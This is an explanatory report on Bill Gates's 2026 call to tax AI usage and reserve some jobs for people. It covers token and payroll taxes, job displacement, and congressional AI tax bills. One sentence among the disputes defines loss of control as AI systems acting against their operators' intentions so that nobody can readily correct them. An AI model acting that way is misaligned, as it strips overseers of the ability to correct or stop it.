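# Bill Gates's October 2026 call to tax AI and reserve some jobs for humans

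## What Gates said on CNN and the background needed

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and one of the world's largest charitable donors, spent much of 2026 urging governments to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most human work. He wants them to tax AI and robots, and to keep some jobs for people even where a machine could do them. He made both proposals in an interview with Jake Tapper on CNN's *State of the Union* on Sunday, October 11, 2026. Most reports of the interview are dated October 12 because newspapers ran the story the next day.

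According to The Sentinel's *Bill Gates Urges Society to Decide on AI Taxation*, which carries a report by the Indian news agency IANS, Tapper asked Gates about remarks he had made before the broadcast. Gates had warned that job losses would reach virtually every sector, a breadth he called "unprecedented", and had called for reserving some occupations in education and health care for humans.

Gates replied that he was looking at "how fast these models are improving" and at employers' incentive to use AI instead of people. He said society would have to decide in the years ahead how to "tax AI usage or robot usage" and where to "make sure the human jobs are preserved". He conceded that reserving work for humans "may sound bizarre" to anyone who has not yet grasped how powerful AI is and what it will do to jobs. But he expected people to accept the idea eventually, saying "in fact, we will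 get there."

Gates's argument combines a forecast with a point about incentives. In the remarks that IANS reported, he called for a decision but did not cite a count of jobs already lost, propose a tax rate or name any occupation he would protect. Any terms he has given are in an essay he published in August and the interviews around it.

### The campaign around the interview

Gates first argued for taxing machines in 2017, before the current AI models existed. The news site Quartz asked him about a robot tax, which is a tax on machines that do work people used to do, or on the firms that install them. According to the transcript that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, he answered that there would certainly be taxes related to automation. He gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and Social Security tax on the wages. Gates thought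 the government should tax a robot doing the same job at a similar level. He was thinking of warehouse work and driving, over about twenty years.

By 2026 Gates was talking about nearly the whole economy. In his annual letter, which Fortune (2026) reported on January 9, he wrote that AI would change society more than anything else humans had made. On August 26 he published detailed proposals in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, a long essay on his website in which he called for planning to begin at once. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that interviewed him that week, highlighted three proposals: a tax on firms and people who buy or use AI and robots, a set of jobs kept for humans, and new institutions to manage the change.

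Gates uses the term "Human Reserved" for work that society keeps for people even where a machine could do it. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reported that he compared this category to a nature reserve and gave childcare and jury service as examples. Education and health care came up in the same conversation, which may be where Tapper got them. Gates was describing fields in which AI would also have a role, so he does not seem to have meant that schools and hospitals should exclude it.

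He also talked to The New York Times before the essay came out. In that interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, he said dealing with AI's risks should be "the world's top priority" and accused the technology industry of knowingly playing them down.

In an NPR interview on September 15, Gates discussed his work on fair access to AI and criticized where the technology is heading (Detrow, Ryan and Jarenwattananon, 2026, *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word*). On September 21 he told CBS Mornings that President Trump, who had called claims of serious harm from AI a "hoax", shared a blind spot with most of the public. He explained that people at first take AI for one more technology like those of the past (CBS News, *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*). On September 27 he discussed the physical dangers of AI on NBC's *Meet the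 Press*. Kornick (2026), in *Bill Gates warns artificial intelligence 'powerful enough' to cause 'a billion deaths'*, reported that he wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation rather than concentrate on competition with China.

Gates returned to the subject of tax in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, which aired in late September. He suggested that governments define a unit of labor and treat it the same whether a person or a machine supplies it. A company that replaced workers would then owe an equivalent payroll tax on the automated work, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* uses the label that payroll tax usually has on American pay slips, the initials of the Federal Insurance Contributions Act.

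The CNN interview came about two weeks later. Gates has since widened the list of things he would tax. On November 6, Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* that he thought a tax on billionaires would be necessary to deal with inequality in the AI era, with philanthropy working from whatever was left over. Such a tax falls on rich people regardless of how they got rich, and would not change the price of a robot. On December 3, Gates appeared at an Axios event. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, also from early December, he suggested seven steps for lawmakers to begin in January.

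### Tokens and how firms pay for AI

Gates speaks of taxing "AI usage", and the obvious unit for measuring it is the token. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text that software has first cut into tokens, each often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so a thousand words come to about 1,300 tokens. Images and sound are also converted into tokens. Many models also generate tokens for intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers generally pay for these tokens even though they may not see them.

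Businesses that build on someone else's model usually pay per million tokens, with output costing more than input. Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly subscription or use a free version. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity rather than tokens.

A token tax is a tax on the use or sale of AI, and a government could charge it per token or as a share of what the tokens cost. The two methods can raise very different amounts. Suppose a firm has a model answer 25,000 customer emails a year, each taking 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each email costs 1.35 cents, and the year's bill is $337.50. A tax of 10 percent of the bill raises $33.75, while a tax of $1 per million tokens raises $62.50. If the developer then halves its prices, the percentage tax raises half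 as much, but the per-token tax still raises $62.50, which is now twice as large a share of the bill. The per-token tax on the same email can also differ between models, because developers split text into tokens in different ways.

### Payroll tax, expensing and the tax base

A payroll tax is a tax on wages. In the United States, the employer and the employee each pay 6.2 percent for Social Security, the federal program of pensions and disability benefits, up to a yearly ceiling on wages ($184,500 in 2026). Each also pays 1.45 percent, with no ceiling, for the hospital part of Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. High earners pay a further 0.9 percent that their employers do not match. For most workers, the combined total is 15.3 percent of wages. Most economists think workers bear more than half of this, because employers recover much of their share by paying lower wages.

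On a salary of $50,000, the two halves of the payroll tax come to $7,650 a year. If the clerk who used to answer the 25,000 emails earned that salary, the government loses $7,650 in payroll tax and collects $33.75 from a 10 percent token tax on the replacement. The prices are invented, and an AI agent that works for hours on a hard task can use many millions of tokens, so the gap will often be smaller. Still, when a machine does the work for far less than the wage, a modest tax on the machine's cost cannot replace a tax on the wage. That may be why Gates, talking to Klein, spoke of taxing a unit of labor, though someone would then have to decide how many units an answered email contains.

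Expensing means deducting the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year a firm buys it, instead of over several years. Congress made full expensing permanent for most business equipment in 2025. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, expensing a $50,000 robot cuts a firm's tax that year by $10,500. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cut its tax by $2,100 a year. The total is the same, but expensing is worth more to the firm because it gets the savings sooner.

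Gates argues that the tax system favors machines. In the August essay, he wrote that an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot "right away as a business expense" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His comparison omits that a firm also deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, so this immediate write-off, called expensing, gives the robot the same treatment as the worker's pay. The payroll tax, however, has no counterpart for machines. A firm that rents AI by the token buys no equipment and deducts the bill at once as an ordinary running cost, with or without expensing. Expensing therefore matters to buyers of robots and owners of data centers, and much less to an office that replaces clerks with a subscription.

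A tax base is the total of income, sales or property on which a government charges a tax. The federal government relies heavily on taxing wages. In fiscal year 2024, payroll taxes brought in about 35 percent of its revenue, individual income tax about half, and corporate income tax about 11 percent. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income that individuals report. If they account for a similar share of the income tax, taxes on wages supply roughly two-thirds of all federal revenue. In a column responding to the August essay, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni concluded that taxes on wages pay for the safety net that people will need when AI erodes those wages.

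If the firm with the emails keeps what it saves on the clerk, its profit rises and the government recovers some of the lost money through corporate tax. But corporate tax goes into the general budget, whereas payroll tax goes to the trust funds that pay Social Security and hospital benefits. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to its customers, there is no extra profit to tax.

### The four disputes

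Much of the disagreement over Gates's proposals is about how much work AI will take over, and how soon. Gates assumes that displacement, the loss of all or part of a job to a machine, will be broad and fast. People who expect new jobs to appear, as they did after earlier inventions, see little reason for a new tax or a list of protected occupations. Those who share his expectation still have to explain what the employment figures show so far.

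The dispute over the tax is partly about its purpose. Gates has said that governments will need the revenue, and he told Klein that cost savings alone should not set the pace of automation. These two aims conflict, because the tax would raise little money if it persuaded firms to keep their workers instead of automating. It is also unclear whether the tax would help workers at all or mainly make useful tools more expensive.

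Even people who agree with Gates on tax disagree about reserving jobs. Etzioni wrote that he would sign the robot tax tomorrow, but he rejected Human Reserved and the proposed new institutions. A rule that only a person may do a job protects whoever holds it but makes someone else pay more, such as a parent who could have used a cheaper machine for childcare. Gates thinks the extra cost is worth it for some work. His critics want to know who would draw up the list of reserved jobs and how a job could be removed from it.

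People also disagree about where the worst danger from AI comes from, a question that goes well beyond jobs. Gates considers misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, a greater threat than loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The ranking affects which safeguards a government would fund first, because keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals does little about a system its own developer can't control.

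## Gates's case for taxing AI and reserving some jobs for people

Gates expects AI to leave many displaced workers without comparable jobs. People have said this about earlier machines and been wrong. The standard counterexample is American farming, where most of the jobs disappeared and people found other work, much of it in offices. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of his August text, Gates gives two reasons why that history is a poor guide to AI. The shift from farms to offices took several generations, which gave farmers' children time to train for different work. The new jobs also required human thinking, which machines of the time couldn't do.

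Gates's argument depends on the claim, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026), that "AI for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition." When tractors replaced manual labor, many of the displaced workers moved into mental work. A claims clerk who loses her job to an AI model and retrains as a paralegal may find that the same model is able to do her new job before she finishes the course. Gates also told The New York Times that AI will spread across the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to absorb workers from another, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

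Gates expects some new jobs, but he thinks that without intervention there will be "far fewer" of them than the jobs people hold today, as Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported. He thinks the jobs most at risk are entry-level and mid-level, while most of the new ones will need skills that take many years to learn.

Gates expects smaller net job losses in software engineering, because people will want more software as it gets cheaper, as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. Earlier machines often created jobs by making a product cheaper, so that customers bought more of it and firms hired people for the parts the machine couldn't do. Gates doesn't count on that this time because, if AI can do those parts too, firms will meet the extra demand with more AI. His forecast depends on how many tasks people will go on doing better than machines,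 and for how long. Nobody knows that, but he told Axios he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market.

### Why he expects the change within about a decade

Gates thinks AI could transform law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing over about ten years. In the 1980s, an office that wanted personal computers had to buy the machines and train its staff, but AI runs on devices people already own, and they can use it in ordinary language.

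Gates expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first jobs affected. He expects the effects to spread next to tasks that still require trained workers, such as assessing loan applications, analyzing data and deciding which patients need care first, and then to physical work as robots improve. In the essay he predicted that robots would compete with people for some construction and hospitality tasks by the end of the decade, and he told GeekWire that robots able to do physical jobs were probably only a couple of years away. He thinks many Americans miss this because much of the advanced robotics work is happening in China.

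Gates himself says AI has hurt office jobs only modestly so far. He cites a Stanford study in which employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations (those where current AI can do a large share of the tasks) but not among their older colleagues.

In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, long extracts from his essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Gates (2026) says the biggest change for workers will come when AI can do a job with almost no errors. Until then, a firm has to pay someone to check the output, which reduces the saving. Afterwards, it can let the AI run unsupervised and has every financial reason to. If he is right, employment in an occupation could hold up for years while the models improve, then drop quickly. Small job losses today would then be poor evidence of whether large ones are coming.

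Gates compares the risk with the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and stayed above 10 percent for much of the following decade. He says AI may not push unemployment that high. But most of the jobs lost in the 1930s came back when demand and investment recovered, and he does not expect jobs that machines have taken over to come back.

### Why he doesn't leave the decision to employers

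Competition may force an employer to replace staff she would rather keep. Gates writes of a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. Suppose two firms bid for a 1,000-hour cleaning contract at those rates, with labor as their only cost. The firm with human cleaners has to charge at least $20,000 to avoid a loss. The firm with robots spends $10,000, so it can bid $16,000 and make $6,000. Its rival would lose $4,000 at that price, so it must either buy robots or give up the contract. If neither firm automates, a start-up can enter with robots and underbid both.

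In an industry like contract cleaning, once every bidder has robots, competition pushes the price toward $10,000 and the customer gets most of the saving. This seems to conflict with Gates's claim that without intervention the gains will go to a small group. Both can be true if a few companies control the best models and robots and can charge a lot for them, or if the firms that automate have little competition.

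The human cleaners lose in either case. They could keep their jobs by accepting less pay, but no one will offer them more than the robot's $10. Gates also calls work a key source of dignity and social connection, and mentions research suggesting that factory closures in parts of the United States contributed to deaths from opioid overdoses. A monthly payment from the government would replace the lost income but not prevent these other harms.

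A tax or a legal restriction applies to every competitor in the country, so an employer who keeps her staff doesn't lose contracts for doing so. This is the best reason for involving the government, and it holds even if most employers are well-meaning. Gates wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow down AI itself worldwide, but he doesn't expect one because the economic and geopolitical pressures are too strong. Taxing AI and reserving jobs would instead slow its use at work, and a single country can start doing that without waiting for others.

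### What the tax is for

Gates starts from the fact that an employer owes payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot at once. This report later considers how much this actually favors the robot. Gates concludes that governments should tax tokens and robots, both to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

Gates expects governments to need the money because AI will reduce their income while increasing the demands on them. People who work fewer hours pay less income tax and need more help. Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that Gates wants the help to reach workers who lose their jobs to machines, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where losses are concentrated. He calls the tax one part of a wise response and has since said that a tax on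 billionaires will also be necessary.

Gates also wants the tax to spare what he calls "purely beneficial" uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. That will be hard to write into law. A token carries no record of its purpose, so the tax office would have to rely on the type of customer or the customer's stated purpose. Many beneficial uses also reduce employment. Gates lists triaging patients among the tasks AI will take from trained workers, and a hospital that automates triage may well treat people more cheaply because it employs fewer nurses. Exempting hospitals would remove the tax's protection for jobs at one of the largest employers in many towns, but taxing them would pass some of the cost on to patients.

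### Taxing a unit of labor

On September 29, Gates described to Ezra Klein a tax on units of labor, which would be based on the work done rather than on the machine. The News International quoted him as saying that an employer who used a robot would be "paying the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay". TechSpot reported that he thought companies could pay the tax out of what they save by not employing people.

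A tax on units of labor would raise far more than a token tax. The clerk in the earlier example earned $50,000 a year, and a model now answers the same 25,000 emails for $337.50. A 10 percent token tax raises $33.75. A tax on units of labor, set to match the clerk's payroll tax, raises $7,650, about 23 times the cost of the AI. That replaces all the payroll tax the government loses when the clerk leaves, however cheap tokens become.

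Such a tax still wouldn't save the clerk's job. With the tax, the AI costs the firm just under $8,000 a year, while the clerk costs $53,825, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. The tax can make a difference only where a person and a machine cost nearly the same. A worker on $20 an hour costs an employer $21.53 with payroll tax. If a robot's owner had to pay both halves of that tax, $3.06 an hour, the robot would be cheaper only once its own cost fell below $18.47. If robots get 20 percent cheaper every year, the tax delays the switch by about eight months, the time it takes for a robot's cost to fall from $21.53 to $18.47. In this example, Gates's phrase "a little" is accurate, and the tax helps public revenue much more than it helps the worker.

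The difficulty is choosing a unit to tax. The clerk's old salary is a convenient measure in the year she leaves, but ten years later nobody will know what the firm would have paid her. A start-up that has used AI from its first day never had a clerk. If the tax were based on the hours a person would have needed, a shopkeeper who uses AI to answer messages she used to ignore would be taxed for an employee she could never have afforded. If the tax covered only firms that had laid people off, competitors that never hired anyone would escape it, and Gates expects such competitors to drive automation.

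### What has changed since 2017

The idea of equal treatment goes back to the robot tax Gates suggested in 2017. In that respect, his proposal to Klein is closer to the original than the essay's token tax is. But *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017), the transcript of the Quartz interview, shows that he had a more hopeful plan then for the people the robots replaced.

Gates wanted displaced workers to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. These jobs needed human empathy, he argued, and far too few people did them. If displaced workers could move into them with the money, the training and a sense of fulfillment, society would be better off. The robot tax would replace lost income tax that had helped fund public services. It would also slow automation somewhat, giving governments time to learn which retraining programs worked. Gates didn't think businesses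 could do this by themselves, because much of the new work would be for people with low incomes.

In 2026 he no longer relies on that move. In the August essay he wrote that you can't tell a 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction to work in an elder care facility and expect them to find it fulfilling. Nine years earlier he had suggested a similar move for displaced workers, although even then he mentioned fulfillment as a condition. He also used to assume that care and teaching would remain human because machines couldn't do them. Now he thinks society may have to keep machines out of some of this work.

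Gates has also become more willing to support bans. In 2017 he told Quartz that taxation was "certainly a better way to handle it than just banning some elements of it". He now wants both a tax on AI and some jobs reserved for people.

Gates's proposals follow a change in his view of the technology. He told The New York Times that three advances had stunned him: the graphical user interface in 1980, OpenAI's 2022 demonstration of what became ChatGPT, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code this year. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he now considers Claude Code better at it than he is in a meaningful sense. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens* suggests that the argument for a robot tax has changed less than the number of people who expect to need one. That is a fair description of the argument for the tax, but in 2017 Gates still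 thought displaced workers could find other work.

### Human Reserved

Gates traces the idea of Human Reserved partly to watching his father's professional caregivers. His father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020, and in the later stages he had caregivers day and night, who could tell when he was hungry even if he couldn't say so. Gates calls something in that care "irreplaceably human" and writes that no robot could or should have provided it.

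Gates compares reserving jobs for people to setting aside land as a nature reserve. People could build roads and houses on the land but choose not to, because they would lose something they value more. Similarly, a society could have a machine that does a job well and still decide to give the job to a person. Redmond Channel Partner points out that this differs from the usual argument for keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises an AI system. That argument depends on the system making mistakes, so it gets weaker as models improve, whereas Gates's argument would still apply if a machine made none.

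Gates gives two reasons for reserving work for people, and they justify different rules. The first is economic. A machine would displace many people who can't easily change jobs, like the 55-year-old construction worker. These workers no longer need a rule protecting their jobs once they retire. This fits the temporary protection Gates described to Axios, using the example of manufacturing workers near the end of their careers. A government could let current workers keep their jobs and allow machines to replace those who leave.

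The second reason is that people care about dealing with a human being. Gates asks readers to imagine hearing from a robot that they have an incurable disease. He sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't break the news, but thinks it shouldn't. Childcare and jury service, the examples he gave Axios, seem to fit this reason too. Such work could stay human forever, since patients in fifty years may want a human doctor as much as patients do now.

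These examples differ greatly in how many jobs they would protect. Childcare employs a lot of people. Telling a patient that an illness is fatal is one task within a doctor's job, and a hospital could keep a human for that conversation while automating much of the rest. Jury service is a civic duty that takes most jurors a few days. People can be right that some moments need a human, even if reserving those moments would save few jobs.

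For education and mental health care, Gates proposes that a human be in charge and use AI to do more. The Next Web contrasts his list of protected work with his prediction last year that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade. The two are compatible if he was predicting what AI will be able to do, not what people should let it do. But putting a human in charge doesn't determine how many people are employed. If AI lets each therapist see twice as many patients, a country can treat twice as many people or employ half as many therapists. Treating more people is more likely where there is a shortage of therapists, as there is in much of the world.

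Gates suggests reserving some jobs for people now and bringing AI into them slowly, over years or decades, while committing to keep some of them human. Countries may choose differently. He mentions Japan, which has too few young caregivers and might welcome robots in elder care, while another society might insist on human caregivers.

It is less clear how Gates would hold employers to the boundary. The Next Web describes the mechanism as a tax rather than a prohibition, while The Philadelphia Inquirer carried an account in which Gates wants to prohibit AI from replacing people in some jobs. The second account fits his essay better because he asks there how to stop companies from using robots for reserved work. Such use would hardly be a problem if companies only had to pay a tax. A prohibition would have precedents, since some laws already reserve particular work for people.

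### What 40 percent means

Gates has tried to work out how many jobs a society could reserve for people. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it" he could imagine reserving 40 percent at first, but no more. Even that was harder to reach than he had expected. The figure is his upper limit for an extreme version of the policy, and he has not called for reserving that many jobs. He also did not predict that the other 60 percent would disappear. People in those jobs would have no special protection, but many might keep them for other reasons.

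About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, so 40 percent would be roughly 64 million. Caregivers, teachers and jurors make up far fewer than that, so Gates has to protect many other jobs temporarily, and he also has each person work less. He told GeekWire that he had worked with the AI model Claude to look for ways to reach 40 percent with shorter workdays and earlier retirement, which would spread the remaining work among more people.

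This makes the number harder to interpret, because Axios reported it as a share of jobs and GeekWire as a share of work. If the reserved work amounts to 40 percent of the hours people work today, it would employ 80 percent of today's workforce if everyone who did it worked 20 hours a week instead of 40. If 40 percent is instead the share of today's jobs that remain after halving the week, the reserved work amounts to only 20 percent of today's hours and would employ half as many people as on the first reading.

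Shorter days would also reduce pay unless hourly wages rose. Someone who worked half the hours at the same rate would earn half as much, and the government would have to make up the difference, perhaps partly with revenue from an AI tax. Gates spoke of reserving 40 percent only at first, so the share would presumably fall as the temporary protections ran out.

### His reply on inefficiency, and his own interests

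Economists objected to the robot tax as soon as Gates suggested it. According to Pringle, the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers warned in 2017 that it risked being "protectionism against progress". Gates now concedes that the tax isn't optimally efficient, but argues that his critics leave out the broader value of work to individuals and society, and that faster innovation will let us afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

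The first half of this reply is stronger. When a firm replaces its staff, its accounts include the wages it saves but not the costs to the town if hundreds of people lose their work at once. If those costs are large, the cheapest choice for the firm can be the wrong one for society, and a tax could improve matters even by an economist's standards. Gates would still have to show that the costs are large enough, and that a tax on AI would reduce them better than direct help for the town.

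The second half depends on the amounts. Suppose AI would raise a country's output from 100 to 150, and the tax and the reserved jobs reduce that to 140. People are still much better off than before and may gladly give up the 10. If the same policies reduce it to 105, people have given up most of the gain from AI, including some of the cheaper medicine Gates wants. A modest tax might well cost only a little, but reserving 40 percent of jobs would probably cost more than that when machines could do many of them at half the price.

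Gates has a financial stake and a reputation in the industry he wants to tax. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says profits from his active technology investments go solely to his foundation, according to Gizmodo. He told The New York Times that his wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. But a token tax would make the products of Microsoft and its competitors more expensive, so the proposal doesn't look like an attempt to enrich himself.

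### What he leaves open

Gates doesn't set a tax rate, and TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* noted that his essay also lacks a funding mechanism. The rate matters because a tax low enough to keep useful AI cheap may do nothing for workers. Lawmakers would also have to define a unit of labor and decide whether a dishwasher or a self-service checkout is a robot.

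Gates himself lists the main problems with Human Reserved: who decides, by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another doesn't. He says he has no answers yet and wants people to work them out in public. To that end, he proposes that national leaders regularly bring together economists, technologists, labor experts, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions fail. New national bodies would then set priorities across government departments.

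Trade is the hardest of these problems for a country acting alone. If it reserves sewing for people while its neighbor automates, shops can import the neighbor's cheaper shirts, and the protected workers lose their jobs anyway unless the government restricts imports. Childcare and elder care are safer because the caregiver has to be with the child or patient. Office work is more exposed than sewing because a firm can send it to an automated company abroad within seconds, without going through customs.

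Gates wants a new international organization modeled partly on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He says it will need some cooperation between the United States and China, and that countries with leading AI developers should start meeting now. He hasn't explained how the organization would settle a dispute over reserved jobs or a token tax. Even the domestic part would be difficult. He told Axios that he was proposing a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime, when American politics is more polarized than he has ever known it.

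## The case in Washington for AI taxes to fund jobs and pensions

In August, Gates called for a tax on AI without saying how high it should be. Three Democrats in the House of Representatives had already proposed one at a specified level. Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California announced their bill on August 7, 2026, a day after it was introduced, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). They want to tax sales of AI and spend the money on jobs.

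### What the House bill would tax

The bill would create an excise tax, a tax on the sale of a particular product. It would apply to companies that develop or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots and many other AI products run on. Each company would pay either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), so the tax would begin even if AI had eliminated no jobs.

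Casar told the New York Times newsletter DealBook that the double calculation would stop companies "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token (TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* has extracts from the interview). Companies could reduce a fixed tax per token by defining tokens as longer, but this would have little effect on a tax set as a percentage of the tokens' value, because a token twice as long should sell for about twice as much.

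The token calculation may matter more for AI that companies give away. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services and also processes $8 billion worth of tokens for users of its free chatbot. The tax would be $300 million under the revenue calculation, or $360 million under the token calculation if free tokens count. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens that companies sell, which would exclude the free ones. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation-tracking service's summary, refers to tokens processed, which would include them.

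Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. Under the bill, a company that runs such a model would pay the tax itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, which will be hard to prove. The case is easy if a firm lays off its support staff and installs an open-weight model the next day. But a firm that only stops hiring can say the model helped it grow, and a start-up that never had staff has no workforce costs to reduce.

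The bill also excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might let an administration that dislikes the tax avoid collecting it.

Both rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses U-4, which counts unemployed people who are looking for work and "discouraged" workers, who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. Casar reasons that AI sales and unemployment would grow together, so the money would arrive when people need it. But U-4 doesn't show why people are out of work. A banking crisis could push it above 5 percent, and AI companies would then pay a higher rate for job losses they hadn't caused. U-4 can also stay low if AI pushes people into part-time or badly paid work, because those people have jobs. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year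 to study lower pay and shorter hours, but according to PRIA, the findings wouldn't change the tax rate.

### What the money would pay for

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935 and which employed about 8.5 million people over eight years. Roosevelt's agency mostly hired workers directly, while the new one would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire them.

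The grants would cover 17 areas of work, including childcare, elder care, housing, infrastructure and local news. Each job would be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance comparable to what federal employees get and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training. A person would have to perform the main duties of every job the grants support, a condition that resembles Gates's Human Reserved. A city could still use other money to buy a machine to do the same work.

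Casar opposes distributing the revenue as a basic income. He told DealBook that a small payment to everyone would be "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute, and he compared relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". In an American Prospect op-ed, he asked for a commitment that AI will not leave the country with higher unemployment.

At its starting rates, the tax couldn't keep that commitment. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and 3 percent of that is $1.5 billion. If a job with the required benefits costs $80,000 a year, that would pay for 18,750 jobs, or 15,000 if a fifth of the money goes to training. Other AI companies would pay as well, so the program would be larger. But a million such jobs would cost $80 billion a year, and even if taxable AI sales came to $200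 billion, the rate would have to be 40 percent. At 2 or 3 percent, the program would be closer to a large pilot, so the rising rate is the most important part of the bill for anyone who expects job losses on the scale Gates does.

The press release also says the tax would help offset the tax break companies get for automating a job. In the earlier example, a 3 percent tax on the $337.50 AI bill would be about $10, compared with $7,650 of payroll tax on the clerk, so any offset would be very small at first.

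Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, joined the sponsors on August 20. The House sent the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, and PRIA lists no vote on it. The Congress elected in November meets in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. It would then have to pass the House and Senate, and President Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto.

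### Other plans in Congress

The House bill followed months of similar ideas from Democratic senators. In March, Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable profit, so $100 of it would cost a profitable company paying the 21 percent corporate rate the full $100, compared with $79 for a deductible tax. The money would help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. Schatz was also preparing a bill that would trigger an automatic federal response once unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters.

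In a Time column in May, which her office summarizes in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, a wealth tax and changes to the corporate minimum tax. She wants the money to help pay for health care, education and a guaranteed good job for every American. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed changing how AI data centers are taxed and adding an excise tax, with part of the revenue going to workers displaced by AI. Mark Kelly of Arizona wants the industry to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" but, according to the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank, hasn't specified which tax would fund it.

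Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has a bill that would tax the electricity used by data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste (Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*). That would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what American data centers used in 2023. They use more now, so her revenue estimate looks low. Electricity is easier to measure than tokens, and companies that run open-weight models in large data centers couldn't avoid the tax. But these data centers also stream films and store email, so people who never use AI would pay part of it.

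Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own part of the AI industry. His office's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public shares in the companies. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource whose value comes from books, songs, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations. By this argument, AI companies would owe the public for the material they trained their models on even if no one lost a job. Because the public would hold shares, it would gain if AI did well but could be left with little if the boom ended badly.

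All these plans tax something other than profit, partly because the leading AI developers don't make any. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lose money and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper. Companies that sell them computing power or put AI in their own products are very profitable, but five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. When DealBook told Casar that many economists prefer corporate taxes, he replied that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. The drawback of taxing sales is that companies have to pay even in years when they lose money.

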